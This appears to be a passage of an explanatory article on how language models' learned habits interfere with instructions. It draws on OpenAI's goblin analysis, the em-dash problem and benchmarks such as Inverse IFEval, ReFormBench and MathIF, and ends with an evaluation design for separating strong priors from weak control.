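OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one odd habit to a reward of this kind. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

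Developers gave this reward only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI describes a likely feedback loop, in which the model's own answers became fine-tuning data for later training and made the words more likely. The company removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then, so OpenAI also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding agent.

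### The em dash

Users had more trouble avoiding em dashes, the long dashes that many readers had come to see as a sign of AI writing. According to heise online, ChatGPT kept using them even when people asked it not to, and OpenAI knew about the problem but had been unable to solve it. In a post on 14 November 2025, reproduced by Digital Trends, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when users ban em dashes in their custom instructions, which apply across conversations. Gizmodo reports that some users replied with examples of em dashes that had appeared despite the instruction.

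ChatGPT still used em dashes by default, so the change seems to have given the instruction more influence without removing the habit. The change came two days after the release of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had described as better at following custom instructions. In OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), a user asks for answers of exactly six words. GPT-5 agrees but then answers a question about summer travel with several sentences, while GPT-5.1 keeps to six words. OpenAI chose this single example, so it is weak evidence of how large the improvement was. OpenAI has explained the goblins but not the em dash habit, some of which may come from pretraining.

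### Eight kinds of unusual request

*Inverse IFEval* (ICLR 2026) tests habits like these more widely, using questions that reverse conventions common in fine-tuning data. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more in the same style, and human reviewers checked the results. The final set has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. The examples in the table come from the paper, and the last two columns summarise the English scores of 22 models.

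| Type | Example | Questions | Average score (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question Correction | A sum whose four answer options are all wrong | 90 | 35 | 6–66 |
| Intentional Textual Flaws | Three sentences with one, two and three typing errors | 86 | 60 | 14–88 |
| Code without Comments | A database command with no comments | 82 | 78 | 62–86 |
| Counter-Conventional Formatting | Ten pieces of advice with no list or separate paragraphs | 198 | 45 | 16–73 |
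| Deliberately Incorrect Answers | Ten easy questions, only five to be answered correctly | 186 | 60 | 14–94 |
| Instructional Induction | How far two runners go on a 400-metre path, with their speeds as a distraction | 154 | 54 | 38–71 |
| Mid-turn Instruction Modification | A series of requests, each of which cancels the one before | 108 | 63 | 40–85 |
| Counterfactual Answering | Naming a book's author according to a passage that gets it wrong | 108 | 70 | 46–85 |

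The published counts are 198 questions for code and 82 for formatting. The two numbers are swapped here because the published overall scores come out correctly only that way.

A language model judges the answers. To test the judging, the developers took two model answers to each question and compared its verdicts with scores that human experts had verified. Agreement rose from 88% to 98% after they chose the most accurate judge and prompt for each type and added more detailed scoring guidance. The 98% may be slightly too high because they chose the judges for their accuracy.

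OpenAI's o3 scored highest overall, at 75.7% in English and 76.5% in Chinese. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 were within about two points of it in both languages. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which answers without reasoning first, scored lowest, at 30.4% and 31.4%.

These overall scores mix different abilities. In Question Correction, the model is supposed to object to a faulty question, but the user hasn't asked it to do anything against its habits. The runners question, an example of another type, contains a misleading cue but no contrary instruction. In Mid-turn Instruction Modification, the conflict is mainly between two instructions in the same prompt. These three types make up 352 of the 1,012 questions. The other 660 come closer to testing an instruction against a learned prior.

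Some failures on those 660 have other causes. Claude Opus 4 was told to put three typing errors in its third sentence and put in four, so it had clearly overcome the habit of correct spelling but miscounted. A better example of a habit overriding an instruction is Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, which was told to answer only one of five easy questions correctly and answered all five correctly. The benchmark has no neutral version of each question, such as one that asks for exactly three adjectives instead of three errors, so readers can't tell from its scores how common each kind of failure is.

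The language of the question can also change a model's score substantially. On Deliberately Incorrect Answers, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 58% in English and 95% in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 33% in English and 14% in Chinese. A score in one language is therefore not a reliable measure of how well a model can override its habit of answering correctly in another.

### Rankings and model size

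Good performance on ordinary instructions doesn't guarantee good performance on these. The developers ranked 15 models on both the new benchmark and IFEval, the older test of ordinary requirements. The table shows some of the differences in rank.

| Model | Rank on IFEval | Rank on Inverse IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 4 |
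| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 10 | 8 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 12 | 6 |

The conference version ranks Qwen3-235B-Instruct 15th in its text but 13th in its chart. Most of the models that fell answer without reasoning. Ranks exaggerate small differences when scores are close, but a fall of eight places out of 15 is hard to dismiss.

Larger Qwen3 models scored higher. The two sizes in this table differ in both total parameters and parameters used per token (3 billion and 22 billion).

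| Model | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 49.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 54.2 | 70.6 |

Among the Instruct versions, the larger model did better on all eight types in both languages, but the larger Thinking version did worse on three types in English, including the questions about false passages. The general trend matches the Qwen3.5 experiment, where larger post-trained models were much better at choosing wrong answers on request.

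All the models in *Inverse IFEval* date from 2025. Two experiments from 2026 tested newer models on similar conflicts. They also addressed a weakness in the benchmark's design, which is that its developers assumed every model has the habits they listed.

### What coding agents do without the rule

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding agents behave by default by running tasks with a rule left out. The rules covered matters such as code style, workflow and the format of the final message. A rule counted as opposed to the default if at least five of the nine models tested acted contrary to it when it was left out. Only 287 of the 642 rules in the collection had this evidence, and many of the other labels came from earlier human annotation.

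They then gave 12 models 60 multi-turn coding tasks and scored the models' compliance with 256 of the rules. Accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% overall and from 66.1% to 78.6% on rules that opposed the default. Every model did worse on these rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 points and by 5.81 on average.

This comparison understates the difference between the two kinds of rule, because the overall figure already includes the opposed ones. They account for 51.7% of the verdicts and the other rules for 48.3%, so the gap between the two groups is approximately:

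5.81 ÷ 0.483 = 12 points

Not all of this gap comes from interference. A model that ignored every instruction would still satisfy the rules that match its default, so some passes on those rules don't come from following the instruction. But passing about 72% of the rules that oppose its default suggests that the model usually followed the instruction.

A better overall score can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 was 3.4 points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 overall, but only 0.1 points more accurate on the opposed rules. Huang and colleagues warn that the test can't reliably separate models with neighbouring ranks, so this comparison illustrates the problem but isn't a firm finding about the two models.

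The judging is less reliable than in *Inverse IFEval*. GPT-5.2 took part in about 87% of the verdicts, and when Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two agreed on only 62% of 116 comparable cases. But the gap seems real, because it was positive for all 12 models on the 5,013 verdicts that a program could check without a judge. It averaged 13.1 points on those verdicts, which cover a different mix of rules.

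A consensus of nine models can still be wrong about a tenth. For example, if most models add a summary at the end of a task but one does not, a rule against summaries goes against the habit of most models but matches what that one already does.

### Each model's own format as the baseline

*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by first asking each model a question with no formatting requirements. A ban on bullet points opposed the model's baseline if that answer contained a bulleted list, and agreed with it otherwise. The paper did this for 910 questions and 66 formatting features, then gave ten models 5,000 instructions, each with three formatting requirements.

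Their main score counts a correction as successful only if the model makes it in every instruction where that requirement appears. Suppose a model drops its bullet points when the prompt also asks for headings, but brings them back when the prompt also asks for a particular ending. The correction then fails. The experimenters calculate the success rate for single requirements, pairs and sets of three, and average the three rates. For Kimi K3, the best model, this gives:

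(80.2 + 63.9 + 50.0) ÷ 3 = 64.7%

The other models ranged from 34.0% to 62.3%. These figures are lower than one would expect in everyday use because Gao and colleagues removed the easiest instructions, and a correction counts as failed after a single lapse.

A separate comparison shows how much the direction of a requirement matters. The table gives the percentage of requirements that Qwen3.6-27B satisfied.

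| | Opposed to its baseline | In line with its baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement per prompt | 86.8 | 91.3 |
| Three requirements per prompt | 84.1 | 87.3 |

When each requirement appeared alone, the model failed 13.2% of those that opposed the baseline and 8.7% of the others. If the two groups were otherwise equally difficult, about two-thirds of the failures on opposed requirements would have happened without any conflict. The model can fail even a requirement that matches the baseline by getting details wrong, such as the number or names of the headings.

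The true effect of habit could be larger, because Gao and colleagues took only one baseline answer per question. If a model uses lists half the time, that answer could easily contain a list even though the model has no strong preference for one. Mixing such weak habits with strong ones makes the average difference smaller. Two judging models also disagreed on about 12% of the verdicts, and the experimenters resolved only a sample of these disagreements by hand.

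Model size predicted correction scores poorly across generations. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, from 2025, had the lowest score of the ten models, at 34.0%. The much smaller and newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 40.1%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 60.3%. Each model had its own set of habits to correct, so the tests weren't identical. Still, the scores are hard to explain by parameter count, and changes in training are the more likely cause.

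### Does training against one prior help with others?

Symbol tuning, an early attempt in 2023 to weaken a prior deliberately, taught models to treat labels as arbitrary. The models also improved on flipped labels, which is evidence of transfer, but only to a similar task, since both tasks require learning a labelling from examples in the prompt. We can't tell from this whether the models would also get better at giving a saying a new ending.

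In later experiments, Kim and colleagues changed the balance by adding a few contradictions to pretraining documents, and Wen and colleagues by choosing which text a model trained on next. Like the earlier experiments, these tested conflicts closely related to the training text. OpenAI changed its reward and data to target particular words, which gives no reason to expect better control over lists or comments. The goblins show that a habit can spread well beyond the setting in which developers rewarded it, but there is much less evidence that control spreads in the same way.

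The scores on *Inverse IFEval* offer an indirect check. If post-training mainly taught a general ability to override habits, a model that did well on one type of contrary instruction should tend to do well on the others. Across the 22 models, English scores on deliberate typing errors and false passages correlate at 0.90, but scores on deliberately wrong answers and code without comments correlate at −0.03. Kimi-K2, for example, scored 85% on the code and 25% on the wrong answers.

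So a model can be good at leaving out comments and bad at giving wrong answers on request. The code scores cover a fairly narrow range, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Many of the models also come from the same few developers, and the high correlation may reflect general ability more than control over habits. Still, the pattern resembles the result for children, for whom inhibition training helped mainly with closely related tasks.

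The developers of *Inverse IFEval* are optimistic that further post-training would help. When they drew 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of the five models they tested approached or passed 90%. This is a generous test. If a model had only a 10% chance of following an instruction each time, its chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be:

1 − 0.9³² = 97%

Judging errors also add up. If a judge wrongly accepted 2% of bad answers, independently each time, it would accept at least one of 32 bad answers 48% of the time. Still, the result suggests that models can sometimes produce the requested answer. That matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, but the result doesn't show whether training on one type of request would help models follow the others.

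A general reminder can help without any training. Gao and colleagues added instructions for Qwen3.5-9B to identify every requirement, plan a minimal structure, leave out anything the user had not requested and check the answer. The correction score rose from 40.3% to 46.1%, even though the instructions didn't mention any particular habit. Some of the model's failures were therefore not due to a lack of skill. However, all the requirements concerned formatting, so the improvement might not extend to false statements or altered quotes.

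### Defaults that should resist a request

Developers may reasonably want a model to keep some defaults even when instructed otherwise. A model that gave false information whenever asked would be easy to misuse, since anyone could ask it to misstate the dose of a medicine. A low score on a test that asks for deliberately wrong answers could therefore be a sign of successful training.

*Inverse IFEval* rewards accuracy in some tasks and penalises it in others. In Question Correction, the model should give the correct answer even though it is not among the options. In one case, Claude Opus 4 worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, saw that 75 was not an option and chose 45. In Deliberately Incorrect Answers, the model should give a wrong answer because the user asked for one.

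Across all 22 models, the correlation between scores on the two types was only 0.03, so there is little sign that a stronger commitment to accuracy makes a model worse at departing from it. GPT-OSS-120B did fit that pattern, with the best English score on the first type, 66%, and one of the lower scores on the second, 33%. But o3-mini scored 63% and 94%, which shows that a model can be good at objecting to a faulty question and still give wrong answers when a user clearly wants them.

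The argument for resistant defaults is also much weaker for style. A ban on bullet points or em dashes deceives no one, and a user may need plain text for a practical reason, such as pasting it into another program. *Inverse IFEval* acknowledges that its requests are not necessarily useful in themselves and compares them to IQ test questions, which measure an ability without resembling everyday problems.

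Even when a model should follow its default over an instruction, it can refuse openly. The user could not tell from Doubao's five correct answers whether the model had declined the request for mistakes or failed to follow it.

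## Does reasoning before answering help the instruction win?

Reasoning before answering usually helps a model follow an instruction that opposes a habit, especially when the model would mostly fail otherwise. When users asked for deliberately wrong answers in English, for example, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 58%, compared with 22% for the version that answers directly. But reasoning can lead a model away from an easy answer it would have got right, and a model that reasons at length about a hard problem may break a simple formatting rule. A technique called prior-aware decoding can strengthen an instruction's effect without reasoning.

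### What written steps change

In the quote item, a direct answer comes right after "Absence makes the heart grow", the words that most strongly cue "fonder". A model that reasons first can write that the ending must be "heavy" and answer right after that sentence. Its own text becomes part of its prompt, so restating the rule could raise I, the instruction term in the two-term model. It could also weaken the prior, because the familiar opening no longer comes immediately before the answer.

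Reasoning before answering can also make a model less likely to follow the instruction. If the model writes out "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" while it reasons, "fonder" is then in its context when it answers. Long reasoning also puts more text between the instruction and the answer, and gives the model more chances to reject an unusual request. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that could follow an unusual instruction but used a familiar method instead. In one case, they treated a simple puzzle as a more complicated one with two cards.

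Thinking in words can hurt people's performance too. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people who had to explain what they saw learned more slowly if a general pattern had exceptions. When language models reasoned step by step on a similar task, they needed up to 331% more rounds to learn the labels. These tasks tested exceptions rather than instructions, but both require an answer that goes against the general pattern.

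### Worked examples and reasoning in PaLM

Wei and colleagues ran an early test of reasoning on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks using PaLM. Larger PaLM models did better when the prompt began with a solved item, and the team also tried adding written reasoning to that item. The table gives percent accuracy using the same solved item with and without the reasoning.

| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
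|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Solved item | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| | With reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | Solved item | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| | With reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Resisting Correction | Solved item | 96.1 | 88.8 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| | With reasoning | 0.8 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 98.4 |

Reasoning helped the three larger models a lot on Memo Trap. It made little difference on Redefine except in the largest model. On Resisting Correction, the solved item alone had already fixed most of the errors. The smallest model did much worse with reasoning, probably because it was too weak to write useful reasoning.

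Without reasoning, the model was scored as usual on its choice between two fixed answers, but with reasoning it had to write an answer that matched the correct one exactly. The gains on Memo Trap are therefore more impressive than they look, and a score near zero doesn't mean the model always gave the habitual answer.

Adding "Let's think step by step" without a solved example mostly failed. The largest model scored 0.3% on Memo Trap and 17.0% on Redefine. Wei and colleagues found that the models often wrote only blank lines instead of reasoning, so these scores are weak evidence about whether reasoning helps. PaLM was also a base model, and developers have since trained models to reason before they answer.

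### Reasoning and direct versions of Qwen3

*Inverse IFEval*, the benchmark of eight kinds of unusual request, includes a more recent comparison of two pairs of Qwen3 models. In English, the reasoning versions scored 19 points higher overall at 30 billion parameters and 14 points higher at 235 billion. The table gives the English scores by request type, rounded to whole percentages.

| Type | 30B, direct | 30B, reasoning | 235B, direct | 235B, reasoning |
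|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately Incorrect Answers | 14 | 57 | 22 | 58 |
| Intentional Textual Flaws | 14 | 47 | 36 | 57 |
| Counter-Conventional Formatting | 16 | 31 | 22 | 58 |
| Counterfactual Answering | 46 | 72 | 52 | 69 |
| Mid-turn Instruction Modification | 40 | 60 | 59 | 65 |
| Instructional Induction | 38 | 48 | 47 | 40 |
| Code without Comments | 76 | 76 | 85 | 80 |
| Question Correction | 27 | 11 | 35 | 6 |

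The reasoning versions did much better when asked to give wrong answers or make typing errors on purpose. These requests also require counting. For example, the model may have to get exactly five of ten questions wrong, so part of the gain may come from better planning. The reasoning versions did no better at leaving comments out of code, which the direct versions already did well.

They did far worse on Question Correction, where the model should object that none of the options is right. The Chinese scores also fell, from 45% to 17% in the larger pair and from 34% to 18% in the smaller. The prompts in this task contain no contrary instruction. A model can work out that every option is wrong and still choose one, as Claude Opus 4 did with the weight of the empty cup.

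Training may have taught the Qwen3 reasoning models to choose a listed answer in every case, although the benchmark didn't test this. Reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since o3-mini and GPT-OSS-120B also reason and scored above 60%.

The reasoning and direct versions of Qwen3 also had different post-training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference between them. Doubao-Seed-1.6 gives a cleaner comparison because the same model can answer with reasoning on or off. It scored highest with reasoning on. In Chinese, however, it scored lower when the choice was left to the model than when reasoning was off.

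### Larger models and harder conflicts

A model can also use more computation by having more parameters, without writing more text. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures computation by parameter count and does not vary written reasoning. It tests 47 models that accept images, including open models with 1 to 110 billion parameters, on seven kinds of conflict. These include harder "squared" versions of the Stroop and flanker tasks, in which the model has to resolve two conflicts at once. The table gives the average percent accuracy on some of the tasks.

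| Task | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| Name the colour of a word | 96.8 | 93.1 |
| Identify the middle letter | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| Name an object with a word printed over it | 97.7 | 81.3 |
| Judge a property, such as mood, despite a label | 97.1 | 56.2 |
| Say where an animal lives, or similar, despite the scene | 95.1 | 69.4 |
| Squared Stroop | 59.1 | 36.6 |
| Squared flanker, with letters | 56.4 | 32.9 |

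Conflicting words lowered colour-naming accuracy by only about four points when each image tested a single word. This supports the idea that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 40-word images largely because the lists were long, although the two experiments tested different sets of models.

In the animal task, the model might see an image of a giraffe in the ocean and have to name the animal's natural habitat. The right answer is the one the model learned in training, and the image is a distraction. So a better score means that the model relied more on its prior, unlike in most of the tests discussed so far.

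On the ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, small models did worse on incongruent trials, while large models did about equally well on both kinds. On the squared versions, small models were at chance on both kinds of trial. Large models did better than chance on congruent trials but worse than chance on incongruent ones, so they had learned enough to follow the misleading cue but not enough to overrule it. Wang and colleagues compare this to people who have to answer at a fixed moment. People given under 200 milliseconds guess. With slightly more time, they follow the misleading cue and score below chance, and after about 400 milliseconds they mostly recover.

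Even the largest models did not recover on the squared tasks, so the title's claim holds only for the easier conflicts. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the text gives an average drop of 28.5 points on the ordinary tasks, while the ten task averages in the full results fall by only about 13 points.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning mostly helped or made little difference on the Prize tasks, but Gema and colleagues also designed tasks on which it lowered accuracy. In the simplest, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of Python code, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90% on the probability version and about 80% on the code version.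 With a larger reasoning budget, OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the probability version and improved on the code version.

In the reasoning examined, models sometimes considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details. Distractions from unrelated subjects, such as philosophy, lowered accuracy by about two points at most, so length alone was not the problem.

These questions contain no contrary instruction, and the distraction comes from the prompt, as in the flanker task. Another set comes closer to testing a learned prior. In one question, a room of *n* people has a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the model is asked how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the wording resembles the birthday paradox, a famous probability puzzle. Models often tried to apply the puzzle's complicated solution, and Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse the longer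 they reasoned.

Adding irrelevant statements to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most of all in o3, apparently because the additions made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. Since irrelevant statements should otherwise have lowered accuracy, this is good evidence that the familiar wording caused many of the errors.

Reasoning can also weaken a useful prior. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from details such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to real grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours, but as it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it other students' details and grades largely corrected this.

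Some of the results are weaker evidence that reasoning causes errors. With five distractions in the fruit task, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. But a model may write more because it is already having trouble with the question. When the experimenters set the reasoning budget themselves, R1's accuracy did not fall in this way. Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning whether or not the experimenters set the budget, so the evidence that long reasoning causes errors is stronger for that model.

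### Solving the problem but missing the rule

Models may also focus on a hard problem and neglect a simple instruction about how to present the answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) tested this with MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems, each with one to three extra rules, such as using no commas or writing entirely in lower case. A program checks the rules separately from the solution. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule in only 50.7% of its responses.

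Qwen3-32B solved 70.0% of the problems but followed all the rules in only 43.8% of its responses. So at least 26% of its responses solved the problem but broke a rule.

Responses with longer reasoning followed fewer rules, but harder problems also lead to longer reasoning, so this is weak evidence that length is the cause. Experimenters tested length more directly by inserting the word "Wait" whenever a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about to stop reasoning. On the easiest problems, the model followed fewer rules as they inserted the word more often. This makes length a more plausible cause, though reasoning forced this way in a small model may not resemble ordinary long reasoning.

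They also added "Wait" and the original rule to the end of the reasoning to test whether restating the rule near the answer helps. The table shows the percentages for two models.

| Model | All rules followed: before | After | Problem solved: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 | 21.7 | 31.7 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 59.3 | 70.0 | 63.8 |

After the reminder, both models followed the rules more often but solved fewer problems. The first result is fairly direct evidence that a reminder close to the answer helps models follow rules. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the shorter distance between the rule and the answer. But they didn't test a prompt that stated the rule twice at the beginning, so repetition alone might explain some of the gain.

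Research on attention is consistent with a trade-off. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) examines how reasoning shifts a model's attention away from the user's requirements. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) finds that, on maths problems with added requirements, seven models attended more to the requirements in failed responses than in successful ones. These patterns don't prove that attention caused the failures.

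Some of the neglect comes from training, because training a model mainly to solve problems does little to reinforce rules about details such as commas. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate long solutions to maths problems, its maths score rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, but the share of responses that followed all the rules fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning alone, which rewarded correct solutions, reduced that share to 10.5%.

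This may help reconcile MathIF with *Inverse IFEval*, where reasoning mostly helped. A model that has to answer five of ten easy questions wrongly can use its reasoning to focus on that unusual instruction, whereas on MathIF most of the reasoning goes into the maths. MathIF's rules also don't always oppose a strong habit, so breaking one doesn't necessarily mean that a prior won.

The reasoning itself is particularly hard to control. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave open models such as GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 instructions about the language, format or length of their reasoning, and even the best model followed them less than 25% of the time. Reasoning can also be the habit that overrides an instruction. According to a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models sometimes start reasoning again even when told to answer directly.

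### Prior-aware decoding

Prior-aware decoding strengthens an instruction by changing how a program chooses the next token. Douglas and colleagues derive it from their description of a model as a product of two "experts". One of them, the local expert, follows the local pattern, and we could remove its influence if we knew its predictions. They estimate those predictions by running the same model on a *weakened prompt*, which leaves out the task description. For the quote item, the weakened prompt would be just "Absence makes the heart grow".

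The program then adjusts each possible token's logit:

adjusted logit = full-prompt logit + α × (full-prompt logit − weakened-prompt logit)

α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. If the local expert had a weight of 0.3 and the other expert 0.7, and the weakened prompt captured the local expert perfectly, then α = 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43 would remove the local expert exactly.

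In the two-term model, the margin is I − P with the full prompt and −P with the weakened one, so:

adjusted margin = (I − P) + α × I = (1 + α) × I − P

The method therefore multiplies the instruction's effect and leaves the prior unchanged. The invented probabilities from the quote item illustrate the possible result.

| | "fonder" | "heavy" | Odds of "heavy" over "fonder" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened prompt | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1 to 900 |
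| Full prompt | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 to 2 |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | – | – | 225 to 1 |

The request makes the odds of "heavy" 450 times higher. With α = 1, the program applies this factor a second time, which raises the odds from ½ to ½ × 450 = 225. The margin rises from −0.7 to 5.4, so "heavy" beats "fonder", which the model would normally have favoured.

Douglas and colleagues tested 11 models on Redefine, two other Prize tasks and their own set about altering common sequences. With α = 2, the average probability of a correct answer rose in 41 of the 44 model-task combinations. On Redefine, it rose from 55.7% to 87.2% in Mistral 7B but only from 62.5% to 68.2% in the smallest GPT-2. The median improvement was 40% relative to the original score. They also report a mean gain of 30 percentage points, but the 44 results average only about 15.

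The results show that many of these models had registered the instruction but given it too little weight. The method multiplies the instruction's effect, so it can't help if that effect is zero. It would make matters worse if the effect were negative, as it was when naming a forbidden word made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to use it.

The method also requires running the model on two prompts instead of one and having access to the logits, which companies don't always provide. Someone has to separate the task description from the rest of the prompt, which is easy for a test item but can be hard in a long conversation. An alternative avoids this step by adding an instruction to consider only the most recent text, but it gained less than one percentage point on average.

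The best α also varies. On one task, GPT-3.5's score rose from 28.5% to 29.4% with α = 1 but fell to 24.4% with α = 2. Large values amplify random errors in the logits as well as the effect of the instruction. The models tested included GPT-2, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral, so the size of the benefit for current reasoning models is unknown.

### Which conditions favour reasoning?

Whether reasoning helps overall depends partly on how often the model would follow the instruction without it. Let *a* be the share of items it gets right when it answers directly, *r* the share of its failures that reasoning repairs, and *s* the share of its successes that reasoning spoils. Then:

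accuracy with reasoning = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × r

Suppose reasoning corrects half of the answers a model would otherwise get wrong, but also changes a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones. A model that gets 20% right when answering directly would then improve to 58%, but one that gets 98% right would fall to about 89%. With these invented rates, reasoning helps only if direct accuracy is below about 83%.

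How often each model failed without reasoning could explain much of the difference between the experiments. The direct versions of Qwen3 usually failed to give wrong answers on request, so reasoning had a lot of room to improve their results. Claude Opus 4 made almost no errors on the fruit question without reasoning, so reasoning could hardly change its results except by making them worse.

The rates depend on the task. Reasoning should repair more failures if the rule is short and explicit and the model can check its answer against it, as with a rule about the number of typing errors in a sentence. It is likely to spoil more answers if the prompt resembles a famous puzzle or contains irrelevant details that look useful. The model may also lose track of the rule while solving a difficult problem. A reminder just before the answer is an easy fix, though it may reduce accuracy on the problem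 itself. If the model understands the instruction but gives it slightly too little weight, prior-aware decoding could work as well as reasoning, but it requires access to the logits.

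## How should an evaluation separate a strong prior from weak control?

An evaluation should measure the prior without the instruction, then measure how much the prior still influences the model when the instruction is present. Accuracy alone can't separate a strong prior from weak control, because a model with strong priors and good control can score the same as one with weak priors and poor control.

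Control here means how much of a prior's influence an instruction removes. We can add it to the two-term model as w, the share of the prior that remains:

margin = I − w × P

At w = 1 the prior has its full effect, and at w = 0 the instruction suppresses it completely. Weak control (high w) is therefore a third possible cause of failure, besides a strong prior (high P) and an instruction with little effect (low I).

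### Four explanations for failure

| Explanation | Predicted result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Priors grow faster than control | Larger models obey less often overall, but not on items where their priors are no stronger than a small model's | Priors don't strengthen with size |
| Control overtakes priors at larger sizes | Priors keep strengthening, but beyond some size w falls or I rises fast enough to make models more obedient | Larger models obey more only where their priors are weaker |
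| The model misreads the instruction | It fails neutral items too, and prior strength makes little difference | It passes neutral items and fails mainly where the prior is strong |
| Post-training creates narrow new habits | The tuned model has stronger priors than its base version on a few kinds of request, and interference rises only there | Interference changes equally on every kind of request |

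More than one of these explanations can be true, since the balance between priors and control may change with size.

The result may also depend on how common the test material is. *LMEnt* (2025) describes 12 models trained on Wikipedia. The larger ones learned frequent facts better but improved little on rare ones. If the same is true of sayings, larger models would have stronger priors for famous sayings but hardly stronger ones for obscure sayings, so a test needs to include both kinds.

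*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) lends some support to the explanation based on post-training. It argues that post-training gives models strong priors towards being articulate, knowledgeable and accommodating. Its method resembles prior-aware decoding because it amplifies the difference that a system prompt makes to a model's logits. When models were instructed to refuse off-topic requests, this method raised their refusal rate on those requests by up to 45 percentage points. But an evaluation can attribute such a prior to post-training only if it tests the base and tuned versions of one model on the same items.

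### Step 1: measure the prior on each item

The experimenter measures prior strength on every item with several neutral wordings, such as "Complete this quote", and averages the results, because the average is more reliable than a single measurement.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) established a content moderation baseline by asking two models, without stating a policy, whether to remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 posts from a hate-speech dataset. They then stated a looser or stricter policy and counted only the cases in which it conflicted with the model's baseline decision. In the medical cases, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adopted the looser policy 69% of the time but the stricter one only 10%. A single score for following policies would have hidden this difference.

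A baseline that records only "remove" or "allow" doesn't distinguish a slight preference from near certainty. This can make the instruction seem more effective than it was, because a model whose baseline decision was nearly even might have changed its answer on a second attempt without the instruction. Log-odds show which decisions were close.

### Step 2: write matched versions

| Version | Opening | Request | Purpose |
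|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "Absence makes the heart grow" | None | Measures the prior |
| Congruent | The same | End in "fonder" | Tests the format without a conflict |
| Incongruent | The same | End in "heavy" | Sets the instruction against the prior |
| Neutral | "The gardener's boots were" | End in "heavy" | Tests the instruction without a habit |
| Mention only | "Absence makes the heart grow" | None, but "heavy" appears elsewhere in the prompt | Tests whether the model just repeats a recent word |

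The mention-only version matters because seeing "heavy" in the prompt may be enough to make a model favour it. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) proposes a related control, which had not yet been run. It keeps the facts and possible answers fixed and changes only the rule, in a way that changes the correct answer. It also adds baselines with the rule deleted or shuffled. For the quote, one prompt could ask for "heavy" and another for "stronger". A model that follows the request should switch between them.

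The neutral opening needs a baseline as well, because boots are more likely to be "heavy" than "fonder" even if nobody asks for either word. If Pₙ is the preference for the habitual answer after the neutral opening, the neutral margin is I − w × Pₙ. Subtracting the incongruent margin gives:

interference = w × (P − Pₙ)

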